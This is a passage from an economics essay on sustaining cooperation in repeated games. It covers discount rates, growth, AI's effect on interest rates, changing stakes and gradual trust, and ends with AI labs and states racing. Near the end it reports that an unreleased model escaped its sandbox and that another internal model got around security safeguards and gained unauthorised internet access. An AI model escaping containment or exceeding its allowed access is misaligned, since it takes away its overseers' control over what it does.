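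With ρ at 1 per cent, η at 2 and growth at 2 per cent, r is 5 per cent, the same as the earlier discount rate. Growth of 30 per cent a year is a common benchmark for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. At that growth rate, r rises to 61 per cent.

### When the payoffs grow too

An interest rate of 61 per cent looks disastrous for cooperation, but it applies to a future payoff of fixed size. If the payoffs in a rivalry grow with the economy, next year's are larger than this year's. With 30 per cent growth, compounded continuously, payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 become about 6.7, 4.0 and 1.3 after a year. The yearly weight on the future is then

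exp(−(r − g)) = exp(−(ρ + (η − 1)g)).

The effect of the interest rate on cooperation therefore depends on how far the rate exceeds the growth of the payoffs, so a higher rate does not weaken cooperation by itself. The table gives the weight on a payoff one year ahead, with ρ at 1 per cent.

| | 2 per cent growth | 30 per cent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs grow with the economy, η = 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
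| Payoffs grow with the economy, η = 2 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Payoffs stay the same size, η = 1 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Payoffs stay the same size, η = 2 | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If B needs a year to respond to a defection and nothing else could end the game, these weights are the values of δ. They are all above 0.5, so an honest adviser who knows that B follows the trigger strategy recommends restraint in every case. With η at 2, growth would have to exceed 68 per cent a year to change that advice if the payoffs grow with the economy, or 34 per cent if they stay the same size. Growth makes no difference in the first row because the increase in the payoffs exactly offsets the fall in the value of each unit.

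Faster growth can still end restraint that is already fragile. Suppose A doesn't know whether B is a trigger player or a permanent defector. With payoffs of fixed size and η at 2, faster growth raises the probability of B being a trigger player at which A will hold back from about 1 in 38 to nearly 3 in 4. A hazard rate (the chance per year that the game ends) of 0.5 has a similar effect. With growing payoffs and η at 2, it lowers δ to 0.59 when growth is 2 per cent and to 0.44 when growth is 30 per cent. Neither the hazard nor fast growth would end restraint alone, but the two together do unless B can respond within about ten months.

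A growth boom that both sides foresee may undermine cooperation before the boom begins. Suppose they know that growth will jump to 40 per cent on a certain date and stay there, while their payoffs remain the same size. With η at 2 and a one-year lag, δ will be about 0.44 from then on. Neither side can expect restraint after that date, so by backward induction cooperation can unravel earlier, even if growth is slow today.

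If η is well below 1, growth can push the weight above 1. With η at 0.5 and 30 per cent growth, next year's payoff is about 35 per cent larger, while each unit of it loses only about 14 per cent of its value to growth and 1 per cent to impatience, so its weight is 1.15. The infinite sum behind the 0.5 threshold then has no finite value, but cheating is still worse than cooperating, because it gains 2 points now and loses the equivalent of 2.3 in the first year of punishment alone. The weight stays above 1 if the hazard is small enough, but a hazard of 0.5 a year would lower it to about 0.70.

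Even a weight above 1 on future payoffs can't sustain restraint in a known last round, because there are no later payoffs to weight. It also can't protect restraint where a single defection may win the whole contest, because growth increases the winner's prize too.

### Growth and extinction can produce the same interest rate

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that investors who expected transformative AI would drive long-term real interest rates far above their usual level. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to be dead, so lenders supply less money and interest rates rise. With ρ at 1 per cent and η at 1, their benchmark calculation gives a real rate of 2 per cent when growth is 1 per cent, and 31 per cent when growth is 30 per cent. The same formula adds any risk of extinction to ρ.

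A high interest rate affects cooperation very differently depending on whether it comes from fast growth or from extinction risk. Suppose the real rate is 31 per cent, η is 1 and payoffs grow with the economy. If the rate is high because of fast growth, a payoff three years away has a weight of 0.97. If growth is 1 per cent and the rate is high because of a 29 per cent yearly hazard of extinction, the weight is 0.41. An adviser whose principal faces a three-year response lag would recommend restraint in the first case and cheating in the second.

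An adviser therefore can't determine which advice is right from the level of safe bond yields. An adviser who starts from a market rate that already reflects the danger of extinction would also count that danger twice by including it in the hazard rate.

Unlimited abundance would change the weight of future payoffs more as extinction does than as fast growth does. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) models two extremes: "doom", in which humanity dies out, and "bliss", in which nobody lacks anything. Both have the same effect on asset prices, because in either case one more unit of wealth no longer matters. For two firms competing over profits, bliss would end the game just as doom would. Two governments competing for rank or military power might still care about the next round, because even with unlimited abundance only one of them can be first.

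Chow and colleagues discuss related exceptions to their argument. If people care only about their consumption relative to everyone else's, growth that lifts everyone equally doesn't make an extra unit of consumption less valuable, so expecting such growth doesn't change interest rates. The same holds if new goods keep appearing that people want just as much. States, too, often compete over relative position. If A's payoff is its share of world power, and that share is worth as much in a rich world as in a poor one, the yearly weight is exp(−ρ), or 0.99, whatever the growth rate.

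Uncertainty pushes interest rates the other way. When growth is uncertain, people save as a precaution against the bad outcomes, and the simplest version of the rule becomes

r = ρ + ηg − ½η² × (variance of growth).

If ρ is 1 per cent and η is 2, the real interest rate is 3 per cent both when growth is certain to be 1 per cent and when expected growth is 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Interest rates can therefore be low even when investors expect high growth, if they are unsure enough about it.

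Chow and colleagues supported their argument with data on inflation-linked bonds, which measure real interest rates more directly than ordinary bonds do, and with long-range forecasts covering 89 countries. Within the ordinary range of growth, higher expected growth went with higher real rates. Their data contain nothing close to 30 per cent growth, so the prediction for transformative AI is based on theory.

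### Saving as a contest for AI labour

Interest rates could also rise because savers compete with one another. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI will replace all human labour at some uncertain date and raise productivity growth to 30 per cent a year. The wages workers used to earn then go to whoever controls the AI. In the baseline case, each household's share of this AI labour is proportional to its wealth when the technology arrives.

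Maresca calibrated the households' beliefs to two sets of forecasts, one from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The table shows the resulting interest rates in the first year, before the technology arrives.

| How wealth affects control of AI labour | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | Thirty-year rate, Cotra | Thirty-year rate, Metaculus |
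|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| Proportional | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| Strongly favours the rich | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

A household that owns productive capital earns the ordinary return and also gains a larger claim on future AI labour. Lending the same money earns only interest, so lenders demand a higher rate. All the saving drives down the rent that capital earns, while interest rates stay high.

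Maresca described the result as a form of prisoner's dilemma. Each household saves more to get ahead of the others, but because they all do this, nobody's share changes. They would all be better off if they could agree to save less.

Repeated interaction does little to help these households cooperate. The model has so many households that no single one affects the total, so the others would have no reason to retaliate against one that quietly saved more. The technology's arrival also permanently fixes the shares of AI labour, so a household that fell behind cannot then punish the one that overtook it. Two large firms that can see each other's investment might cooperate more successfully before the technology arrives.

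The size of the effect is doubtful. The model's households begin by saving about 80 per cent of national output, which Maresca acknowledges is extreme, and they all hold the beliefs of people who follow AI closely. But even at the 16 per cent rate, a payoff of fixed size one year away would have a weight of 0.86, far above the minimum for restraint. The contest for AI labour threatens cooperation more than the resulting interest rate does.

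Maresca has since shown that the effect on rates can reverse. In a 2026 model with households that differ from one another, the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year. The equity premium, the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds, rises from 6 to more than 20 per cent. The abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*.

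In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, wealth shifts towards households that own risky assets. The households whose demand sets the price of safe bonds then expect to consume less, even though the economy as a whole is expected to produce more. In the Ramsey rule, g is the consumption growth that these bondholders expect, which may be negative even when the economy is booming.

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, describes how real interest rates can rise and then fall. Temporary optimism about AI increases the demand for investment, which pushes up the real rate. If the optimism lasts long enough for firms to build up a large capital stock, the economy can settle with higher wages and a lower real rate than before. Theory therefore gives no fixed relationship between AI progress and interest rates, so an adviser has to use the principal's own position to work out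 how much weight to give future payoffs.

### Whose discount rate counts

An honest adviser should use the discount rate of whoever it serves. The Ramsey rule describes a household that saves and borrows freely. A firm instead discounts future profits at its cost of capital, the return its lenders and shareholders require, which includes a reward for risk. A political leader may discount the future more heavily than the country does because the leader may soon be out of office.

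AI could widen the gap between the rates at which households and firms discount future payoffs. Wachter and Wachter estimated in 2026 that long-run growth of about 7 per cent a year, with substantial risk, would justify technology companies' spending on AI. In their model, the safe rate rises by about half a percentage point and the equity premium by about 3 points. A firm that is funded by shareholders and about as risky as the market would therefore discount its future profits at a rate about 3.5 points higher, while a household holding safe bonds would see little change.

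The gap is much larger in Maresca's second model. With a safe rate near zero and an equity premium of 20 per cent, a similar firm discounts at about 20 per cent a year. If its profits grow with the economy at 11 per cent a year, a payoff one year ahead has a weight of about 0.91. If its profits don't grow and its rival needs five years to respond, the weight is only 0.37. A bondholder would give the same payoff a weight close to 1, so low bond yields would be a misleading sign of patience in such an industry.

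For a leader, leaving office can be the end of the game. Suppose a leader expects to stay in office for two more years on average, cares about nothing after that, and faces a rival state that needs eighteen months to respond. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, the leader's δ is about 0.44, while δ for a state that expects the rivalry to continue indefinitely is about 0.93. Honest advisers could therefore disagree, with one loyal to the leader recommending cheating and one loyal to the state recommending restraint. A fixed departure date is worse still, because it gives the leader a known last round. A firm and its chief executive can have the same conflict, and tying the executive's pay to the firm's value several years after the executive leaves would reduce it.

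### What bond markets show

Long-term real yields are higher than they were a few years ago but far below what standard models would imply if investors confidently expected 30 per cent growth. In the Mercatus Center podcast episode *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the US 30-year real rate at 2.75 per cent on 31 March 2026, which he called the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives a rate of 1.6 per cent for 10 May 2023, though the two figures may come from different series.

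Halperin thought that monetary policy and the fight against inflation probably explained much of the rise in interest rates since the pandemic. He thought technology firms' heavy borrowing to build data centres was probably also pushing rates up. Such borrowing would raise rates even if no investor expected explosive growth.

In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues concluded from low long-term rates that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will arrive. Low rates are also consistent with investors considering its arrival in that period possible but unlikely, because long yields respond weakly to such a scenario. Suppose the real rate would normally be 2 per cent, but there is some chance of 30 per cent growth for ten years, starting twenty years from now. If the boom were certain, the 30-year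 yield would be nearly 12 per cent. A one-in-five chance of it gives a yield of only about 2.7 per cent, because a bond that would be almost worthless in the boom still has a four-in-five chance of keeping its full value.

Changes in yields around AI news might be more informative than the level of yields. In a July 2026 revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The standard theory predicts that yields rise if AI progress makes investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction.

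The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. Changes around the other 13 were statistically insignificant. No single release explains the pattern. For all releases together, the result remains statistically significant after a correction for testing many maturities at once when Andrews and Farboodi look at 15 trading days on either side of each release, but not when they look at 30.

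In a simple model that takes the results at face value, the average release lowered either investors' expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimated yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations, including Maresca's shift of wealth and the possibility that AI progress makes US government debt look safer, but conclude that they cannot tell from their data which is correct.

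The pattern also depends on which models are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a sample of 47. Yields fell by about 10 basis points around closed releases, rose by about 10 around open ones, and hardly changed when he pooled the two. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward and those that pushed them back. Because open and closed models use similar technology, the difference between them may reflect investors' beliefs about who will profit from AI, or the release dates may coincide with other news.

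These movements are too small to have much effect on restraint. A change of 10 basis points in the discount rate changes the weight on a payoff one year ahead by about 0.001. AI would have to move interest rates much more than this to affect cooperation through them.

### Cooperation when interest rates fluctuate

Pedro Dal Bó, who also ran the experiment on random and fixed endings, studied such swings in *Tacit Collusion under Interest Rate Fluctuations* (2007). Tacit collusion means that rivals keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. Dal Bó worked out the most profitable collusion that firms can sustain when δ changes over time. Under this collusion, prices and profits rise with the average level of δ and fall with its volatility.

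The running example shows why volatility in δ hurts cooperation. If δ is always 0.6, a player who cheats gains 2 points now and then loses 2 points in every later round. Valued in the next round, those losses add up to 5 points, which are worth 3 points today. This is more than the 2 points gained by cheating, so restraint holds in every round.

Now let δ be 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability in each round, and let both players see which it is before they choose. The average is still 0.6, and if steady restraint breaks down, the losses still add up to 5 points in the next round. But in rounds where δ is 0.3, those losses are worth only 1.5 points today, less than the 2 points from cheating, so the players can't sustain restraint in those rounds.

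The players can still restrain themselves when δ is 0.9 and accept defection when it is 0.3. With restraint in only half of the later rounds, a cheat has less to lose, about 2.5 points as valued in the next round. At a δ of 0.9, that loss is worth 2.25 points today, which is still enough to deter cheating. Each side then averages 2 points a round instead of 3. The rounds with a high δ don't make up for those with a low one, because the players were already fully restrained at 0.6 and gain nothing from being more patient. Firms can reduce the loss by lowering their prices only part of the way when δ is low, but they gain nothing by raising them above the monopoly price when it is high.

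Interest rates alone would move δ this much only if rivals responded slowly. With a five-year response lag, the two values of δ correspond to discount rates of about 2 and 24 per cent a year. With a one-year lag, a rate that moved between 2 and 31 per cent would keep δ between 0.98 and 0.73, and restraint would hold throughout. Volatile interest rates therefore pose little threat to cooperation between rivals who can respond to each other quickly, but slower rivals could stop cooperating in years when rates are high, even if the average rate seems low enough to sustain cooperation.

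## Rising stakes and starting small

The payoffs in a rivalry may also jump, peak or fall instead of growing steadily with the economy. Suppose a stake s multiplies every payoff in a round of the running example, so that a round with a stake of 4 pays 20, 12, 4 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player who cheats a trigger player gains twice the present stake and then loses twice the stake in every later round. The twos cancel, so restraint pays when

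s₀ ≤ δs₁ + δ²s₂ + δ³s₃ + …

Here s₀ is the current stake and s₁, s₂, … are the later ones. If all the stakes are equal, the condition gives the usual minimum of δ = 0.5. Making every stake a thousand times larger doesn't change that minimum, because both sides of the condition grow by the same factor, so a large stake is dangerous only if it is large compared with the later ones. The sum on the right includes only later rounds in which both players would otherwise restrain themselves, since a cheat loses nothing in the others.

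### Stakes that level off, fall or stop

Suppose the stake doubles from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, and then stays at 8.

| Stake now | Value now of later stakes, if δ is 0.6 | Lowest δ at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.50 |

Restraint is easy early on because the players have so much to gain later, but the margin shrinks as the stakes rise. The low figures in the last column also assume that restraint continues after the stake levels off. If δ is 0.4 and both players expect to defect once the stake reaches 8, a player who cheats at 4 has no future cooperation to lose, and the same reasoning then rules out restraint at every earlier stake. Rising stakes therefore make the early rounds safer but don't lower the δ needed to sustain restraint over the whole path.

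Suppose the stake peaks at 8 and then halves every round. The later stakes (4, 2, 1 and so on) add up to 8 before discounting, so for any δ below 1 they are worth less than the stake at the peak. Restraint therefore fails at the peak, however patient the players are, and no harsher threat is available. Taking turns to exploit each other could still be an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.5, but one player would have to accept being exploited in the round with the highest stake. If both players expect defection from the peak onwards, the peak acts as a known last round and restraint unravels before it too.

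Restraint is easier to sustain when stakes shrink more slowly. It requires a δ of about 0.56 if they shrink by 10 per cent a round, and about 0.67 if they shrink by a quarter.

Restraint still unravels when stakes double each round up to a known last round, although it looks safe for most of the way. With ten rounds and a first stake of 1, the stake is 256 in round 9 and 512 in round 10. But both players defect in round 10 whatever happened earlier, so the 512 gives them no reason to hold back in round 9, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Doubling also increases the loss from late defection. If a pair restrains itself for nine rounds and defects only in the tenth, each player loses 2 of 30 possible points with level stakes, but 1,024 of 3,069 with doubling stakes.

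How stakes change in later rounds therefore matters more than the size of the current stake. At a δ of 0.9, a player facing a stake of 8 has later stakes worth 72 to protect on the plateau, about 6.5 after the peak, and none in the last round. If the final stake removes the rival, a player who cheats successfully would also have nothing to fear afterward.

### Why cartels may cut prices in a boom

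The stakes for firms that collude on prices change with demand. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, argued that the temptation to undercut is often greatest when demand is high. In their model, demand varies at random, and a boom today doesn't help predict demand tomorrow. A boom therefore raises the gain from cheating without changing the punishment, which is the loss of future profits.

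In a simple example, two firms each earn 1 in a slump and 3 in a boom if both charge the monopoly price, and the two states are equally likely in each round. A firm that undercuts its rival slightly takes all the customers and doubles its profit for one round, but neither firm earns anything afterwards. If δ is 0.55, the expected future profits it gives up are worth about 2.4 today. That is enough to deter undercutting in a slump, when the extra profit is 1, but not in a boom, when it is 3.

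The firms can respond by cutting their prices in booms until each earns only about 1.57. This reduces the gain from cheating to about 1.57, which is what the remaining future profits are then worth. If a boom brings more customers without changing what each is willing to pay, the firms charge less in the boom than in the slump.

This solution requires intermediate prices. In an earlier version of the paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), Rotemberg and Saloner also considered firms that can charge only the monopoly price or the competitive one. Such firms collude in fewer states of demand. In the two-firm example, they would compete in every boom, which would cut the value of future profits to 0.61 and make collusion fail in slumps as well. Rivals that can only restrain themselves fully or not at all face a similar problem when a temporary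 rise in the stakes tempts them to cheat.

As evidence, Rotemberg and Saloner pointed to price wars during periods of high demand among American railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, and to cement prices, which tended to fall when the economy was doing well. A later study of American manufacturing, *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, only partly supports the theory. It reports little sign of price wars in booms or recessions, although prices moved against the business cycle more strongly in industries with high profit margins.

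The theory's prediction also changes if demand moves in lasting cycles. Haltiwanger and Harrington's *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (1991) models firms whose expectations of future demand change along with current demand. The gain from cheating was still greatest in booms, but firms found it hardest to collude in recessions, because a price war would then cost them little. In a related model, from *Collusion over the Business Cycle*, the highest prices firms can sustain in booms may rise if fast growth tends to continue and fall if it tends to reverse. Before recommending restraint when a stake is unusually large, an adviser should therefore ask whether stakes are likely to keep rising or soon fall.

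### Starting small with an unknown partner

Players can sometimes choose how the stakes change over time. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in 1960 that parties who don't trust each other with one large exchange could divide it into many small ones. A party that cheats then gains only the value of one step and puts the remaining steps at risk. *Building rational cooperation on their own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2019) traces the study of starting small to Schelling's proposal for funding public goods in increments. Dividing an exchange limits how much the victim of a betrayal can lose, but it does not remove the problem of a known last step.

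Small early steps can also show what kind of partner the other side is. Game theorists call it gradualism when partners start with small stakes and raise them as cooperation holds. Joel Watson modelled this in *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and a 2002 companion paper, for long partnerships in which neither side knows whether the other is trustworthy. In the best equilibria of the 2002 model, untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly, and two trustworthy partners can build up cooperation however pessimistic they are at first. The 1999 paper adds a strict requirement that the partners would not want to renegotiate their plan, and under that requirement untrustworthy partners take longer to reveal themselves.

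Suppose A and B face ten separate issues in every round, each with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They can try restraint on all ten, or try it on some and defect on the rest. B either is a trigger player or always defects, and δ is 0.9. The table shows how many more points A expects under each of three plans than if both sides defected on every issue.

| Chance that B is a trigger player | Restraint on all ten issues at once | One issue first, then all ten | Cheating on all ten at once |
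|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.5 | 8.2 | 2 |
| 20 per cent | 32 | 35.6 | 8 |
| 50 per cent | 95 | 90.5 | 20 |

At 5 per cent, an honest adviser choosing between full restraint and full defection would recommend defection. If A can try restraint on one issue first, the adviser would recommend that instead, because A risks only 1 point, rather than 10, to find out whether B will cooperate. Compared with full restraint, leaving out the other nine issues loses A 18 points in the first round if B is trustworthy and saves 9 if B is hostile. Starting small is therefore worse for A than full restraint if the chance that B is trustworthy is above one third.

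A's caution hurts the pair more than it hurts A. When B cheats A on an issue, A gets 1 point less than under mutual defection, but B gets 4 points more. Either type of B would have done better in the first round if A had trusted it with all ten issues, so A's adviser may recommend a trial that lowers the pair's total payoff.

The example also assumes that a hostile B defects at the first opportunity. A cleverer B would restrain itself on the trial issue, earn A's trust and cheat on all ten issues a round later. Suppose the next stake is g times the present one, and B plans to cheat exactly once. Measured against mutual defection, cheating now earns 4 per unit of stake. Waiting one round earns 2 now and 4gδ later, where δ is B's own weight on the future. B waits if

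2 + 4gδ ≥ 4, or gδ ≥ 0.5.

If the stake jumps tenfold, any B whose δ is above 0.05 waits for the larger prize, so the trial exposes almost nobody. Doubling the stake exposes cheats with a δ below 0.25, and raising it by a tenth exposes those below about 0.45. Slow increases therefore reveal more cheats than sudden ones, but they take longer. No rising path reveals a cheat whose δ is above 0.5. Such a player usually has reason to keep cooperating once the stakes level off, but it remains dangerous if it privately knows that it will leave soon, or if the largest stake is the last one.

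### What happened when people started small

*One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of raising the stakes at different speeds in a laboratory experiment in Beijing. The 256 participants, mostly students, played in groups of four. In each of twelve periods, members could give a set number of points to a joint project or give nothing. If all four gave, each got back double the points they gave, but if anyone held back, those who had given lost their points. Players knew the current stake but not the later ones, and learned only whether all four had given.

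One set of groups faced a high stake, usually 14 points, throughout. A second set began with six periods at 2 points and then jumped to the high stake. A third started at 2 points and rose in steps of 2 to 12 before moving to the high stake. The table shows the percentage of the 18 groups on each path in which everybody gave.

| Path of the stakes | First period at the high stake after the climb or jump (period 7) | Last period (period 12) |
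|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Low, then a jump | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Gradual climb | 66.7 | 61.1 |

About 70 per cent of the groups on both low-starting paths succeeded during the first six periods, so the jump caused much of the later failure in the groups that jumped. In a group of four, one nervous member was enough to end cooperation. Over the last six periods, the gradual groups did clearly better than those that started high, but their lead over the groups that jumped fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

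The benefit lasted only one period after Ye and colleagues reshuffled the players into new groups. In that period, 86 per cent of those from the gradual path gave, compared with 74 per cent of the others. Players also had no temptation to cheat, since anyone who expected the other three to give did best by giving too. The experiment shows that small steps can build confidence, but it didn't test whether they protect anyone from a partner who would profit from betrayal.

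Andreoni and colleagues included that temptation in a two-player game with exactly two rounds and ten tokens' worth of stakes divided between the rounds. For each token at stake, a player can either keep it or give the partner three. Per token, a player therefore earns 4 by defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 by cooperating with a defector. An earlier experiment by Andreoni and Samuelson had set the division at random. In the new sessions, each player proposed a division and a computer picked one of the two proposals.

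Average joint earnings were highest when players kept 60 per cent of the stakes for the second round, whether or not they had chosen the division. Players seemed to learn this slowly. In two twenty-game sessions with 44 people in all, the share who usually put more of the stakes into the second round than the first rose from 36 per cent in the first six games to 54 per cent in the last six. In a separate forty-game session with 22 people, it rose from 45 to 64 per cent.

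Over the last ten of the twenty games, pairs earned about 10 per cent more when players chose the stakes than when a computer did. For fairly even divisions, the difference was about 19 per cent. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that a sensible proposal signals a willingness to cooperate. Players who propose such divisions may also be more cooperative to begin with, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

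By backward induction, selfish players would defect in both rounds, so Andreoni and Samuelson's theory assumes that some people like to cooperate if they think their partner probably will. Moving part of the stakes to the second round makes trusting a partner in the first less risky and gives others more reason to appear trustworthy. If too much is moved, nearly everyone cooperates in the first round, so players learn little about their partners, and the temptation to defect in the second becomes too strong.

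### When caution costs more than it saves

Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, compared gradual trust with an all-or-nothing choice. In their experiment, 684 students played a game in which a sender could offer no, low, medium or high trust, and a receiver could honour it or default. In the all-or-nothing version, the sender could offer only high trust or none. Each match had a 75 per cent chance of continuing after every round, but the receivers' payoffs shrank by a third each round, which lowered their δ to 0.5 and made default attractive.

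In all four versions of the experiment, one of the eight receivers in each session was a computer that always honoured trust. In the last version, three more were computers that always defaulted. The table shows joint earnings on a scale where 0 is no trust and 1 is full cooperation.

| Version | Gradual trust possible | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Larger losses from default | 0.27 | 0.31 |
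| Smaller gains from cooperation | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Smaller gains and three computers that always default | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Gradual trust raised joint earnings only where untrustworthy partners were common and the gains from trust were modest. It lowered them in the baseline, and the differences in the two intermediate versions were not statistically significant. Senders began with low trust in 54 to 69 per cent of matches, depending on the version, even where most would have offered high trust without a smaller option. As in the example with ten issues, caution protected the sender at the receiver's expense. Human receivers also tended to honour high trust more often when it was the only kind available. Kartal and colleagues suggest that frequent testing may have discouraged people who would otherwise have behaved well.

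As the theory predicts, many untrustworthy receivers imitated trustworthy ones while the stakes were low. In the first round of the baseline, human receivers honoured 59 per cent of low-trust offers, 29 per cent of medium-trust offers and 24 per cent of high-trust offers. A good record at low stakes is therefore weak evidence of how a receiver will behave at high stakes.

Gradualism also needs time. Kartal and colleagues point out that in a game with a known number of rounds, fewer rounds remain after each one, so a sender generally has less and less reason to increase the stakes. They cite an earlier experiment in which employers and workers met for a limited number of rounds, and the successful pairs started with high wages and high effort instead of building up to them. The two-round game of Andreoni and colleagues allows only one increase, and in the best division the second stake was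 just one and a half times the first.

Sometimes a new technology or a change in the market sets the stakes, and the players can't choose the steps. The groups in Beijing that jumped from 2 points to 14 had no way to slow the increase. Rivals in that position can still reduce the temptation if the stake can be divided, as colluding firms do when they accept lower profits in a boom. They could restrain themselves on a few issues first and leave the rest open to competition. If the stake is a single decision that can't be divided, earlier success at small stakes gives an honest adviser little reason to recommend restraint unless enough valuable rounds will follow.

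## Restraint between AI developers and between states as a worked case

Suppose A, a developer of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), asks an honest adviser whether to slow down while competing with its closest rival, B. Restraint means delaying the next big training run until its safeguards are ready, and defection means training at full speed. The payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0. The adviser has to estimate how long the rivalry will last, how soon B would respond to a defection, how the stakes will change, and whether A could win outright.

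### How far the advice depends on forecasts

Published forecasts of general AI differ by decades. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), assuming general AI arrives before 2100. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, since the panel's definition requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

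If the adviser treats each date as the median end date of the rivalry, A and B have about two, six or twenty-four years left. A constant hazard rate is then ln 2 divided by the median years remaining, or 0.35 a year for the shortest forecast and 0.03 for the longest. The table adds a discount rate of 5 per cent a year. Its last three columns assume that B responds within six months.

| Median time left | Longest response lag at which restraint pays | δ | Chance that B is a trigger player at which restraint pays | Largest one-off stake A can resist (ordinary round = 1) |
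|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.75 years | 0.82 | 1 in 8 | 4.6 |
| 6 years | 4.2 years | 0.92 | 1 in 22 | 12 |
| 24 years | 8.8 years | 0.96 | 1 in 49 | 25 |

The last column covers how the stakes change over time. A might face one round with exceptionally high stakes, such as a training run that would win it a whole generation of customers, before the stakes return to normal. On the two-year forecast, A's adviser would recommend cheating if that round mattered five times as much as an ordinary one, but on the 24-year forecast it would have to matter more than 25 times as much.

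With ordinary stakes and a six-month lag, the adviser recommends restraint under every forecast, unless it thinks B is very unlikely to reciprocate. But governments may need longer to discover a secret project and respond. With a two-year lag, δ is 0.45 under the shortest forecast and 0.85 under the longest, so two equally honest advisers to the same state could give opposite advice because they trust different forecasters.

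However, the game can continue after a capability arrives. Two developers could both build general AI within a few months of each other and go on competing for customers, staff and computing power, with just as much to lose from each other's retaliation. If this halves the hazard implied by the two-year forecast, the longest tolerable lag rises from 1.75 to 3.1 years. A government takeover could also end the rivalry long before general AI arrives. A forecast of general AI is therefore at best a rough substitute for a forecast of when retaliation will stop working. It is a worse substitute if both sides come to treat 2028 as the latest possible end, because cooperation could then unravel.

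### When the chance of winning matters more than the time left

The calculation changes if A might win outright before B responds. Suppose again that the prize is 10 a round and that A can no longer win once B responds. The table shows how quickly B must respond, depending on how long a win would take.

| Median time left | Longest lag with no prize | Longest lag if a win takes ten years on average | Longest lag if a win takes two years on average |
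|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 21 months | 13 months | 4.9 months |
| 6 years | 50 months | 20 months | 5.5 months |
| 24 years | 105 months | 24 months | 5.8 months |

If a developer racing unopposed is only about two years from a breakthrough, switching between forecasts changes how quickly B must respond by less than a month. An adviser then learns more by studying how fast a lead would become a decisive advantage than by refining estimates of when general AI will arrive.

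These figures assume that the winner's prize ends when the rivalry does, which is hard to believe if the rivalry ends because the winner has built general AI. Under this assumption and with a six-month lag, restraint is the better choice as long as the chance of winning is no more than 17 per cent on the two-year forecast, or 21 per cent on the 24-year one. If the winner keeps the prize afterwards, those limits fall to about 2 and 13 per cent.

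As before, a prize means A must be more confident that B is a trigger player before it should hold back. If a one-sided defection has a 10 per cent chance of winning, the loser gets 0, and the prize ends with the rivalry, the minimum probability rises from 1 in 8 to 1 in 3 on the two-year forecast, and from 1 in 49 to 1 in 8 on the 24-year forecast.

All of these inputs are hard to estimate, and the size of the prize may be the hardest. In its November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI favours a market in which many firms can succeed over a race with one winner. If A and B both expect that kind of market, a lead is worth little more than ordinary success. States fear losing more than firms do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow down but insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. An adviser who shared that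 view would assign a much lower payoff to a state that came second than to a firm that did.

### Slowing down alone

Repeated-game theory explains reciprocal restraint, in which each side holds back only as long as the other does. But most of the slowing in 2026 was unilateral.

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. According to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI said the September pause had "a real competitive cost" and complained that it makes such decisions without knowing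 whether other developers follow comparable standards.

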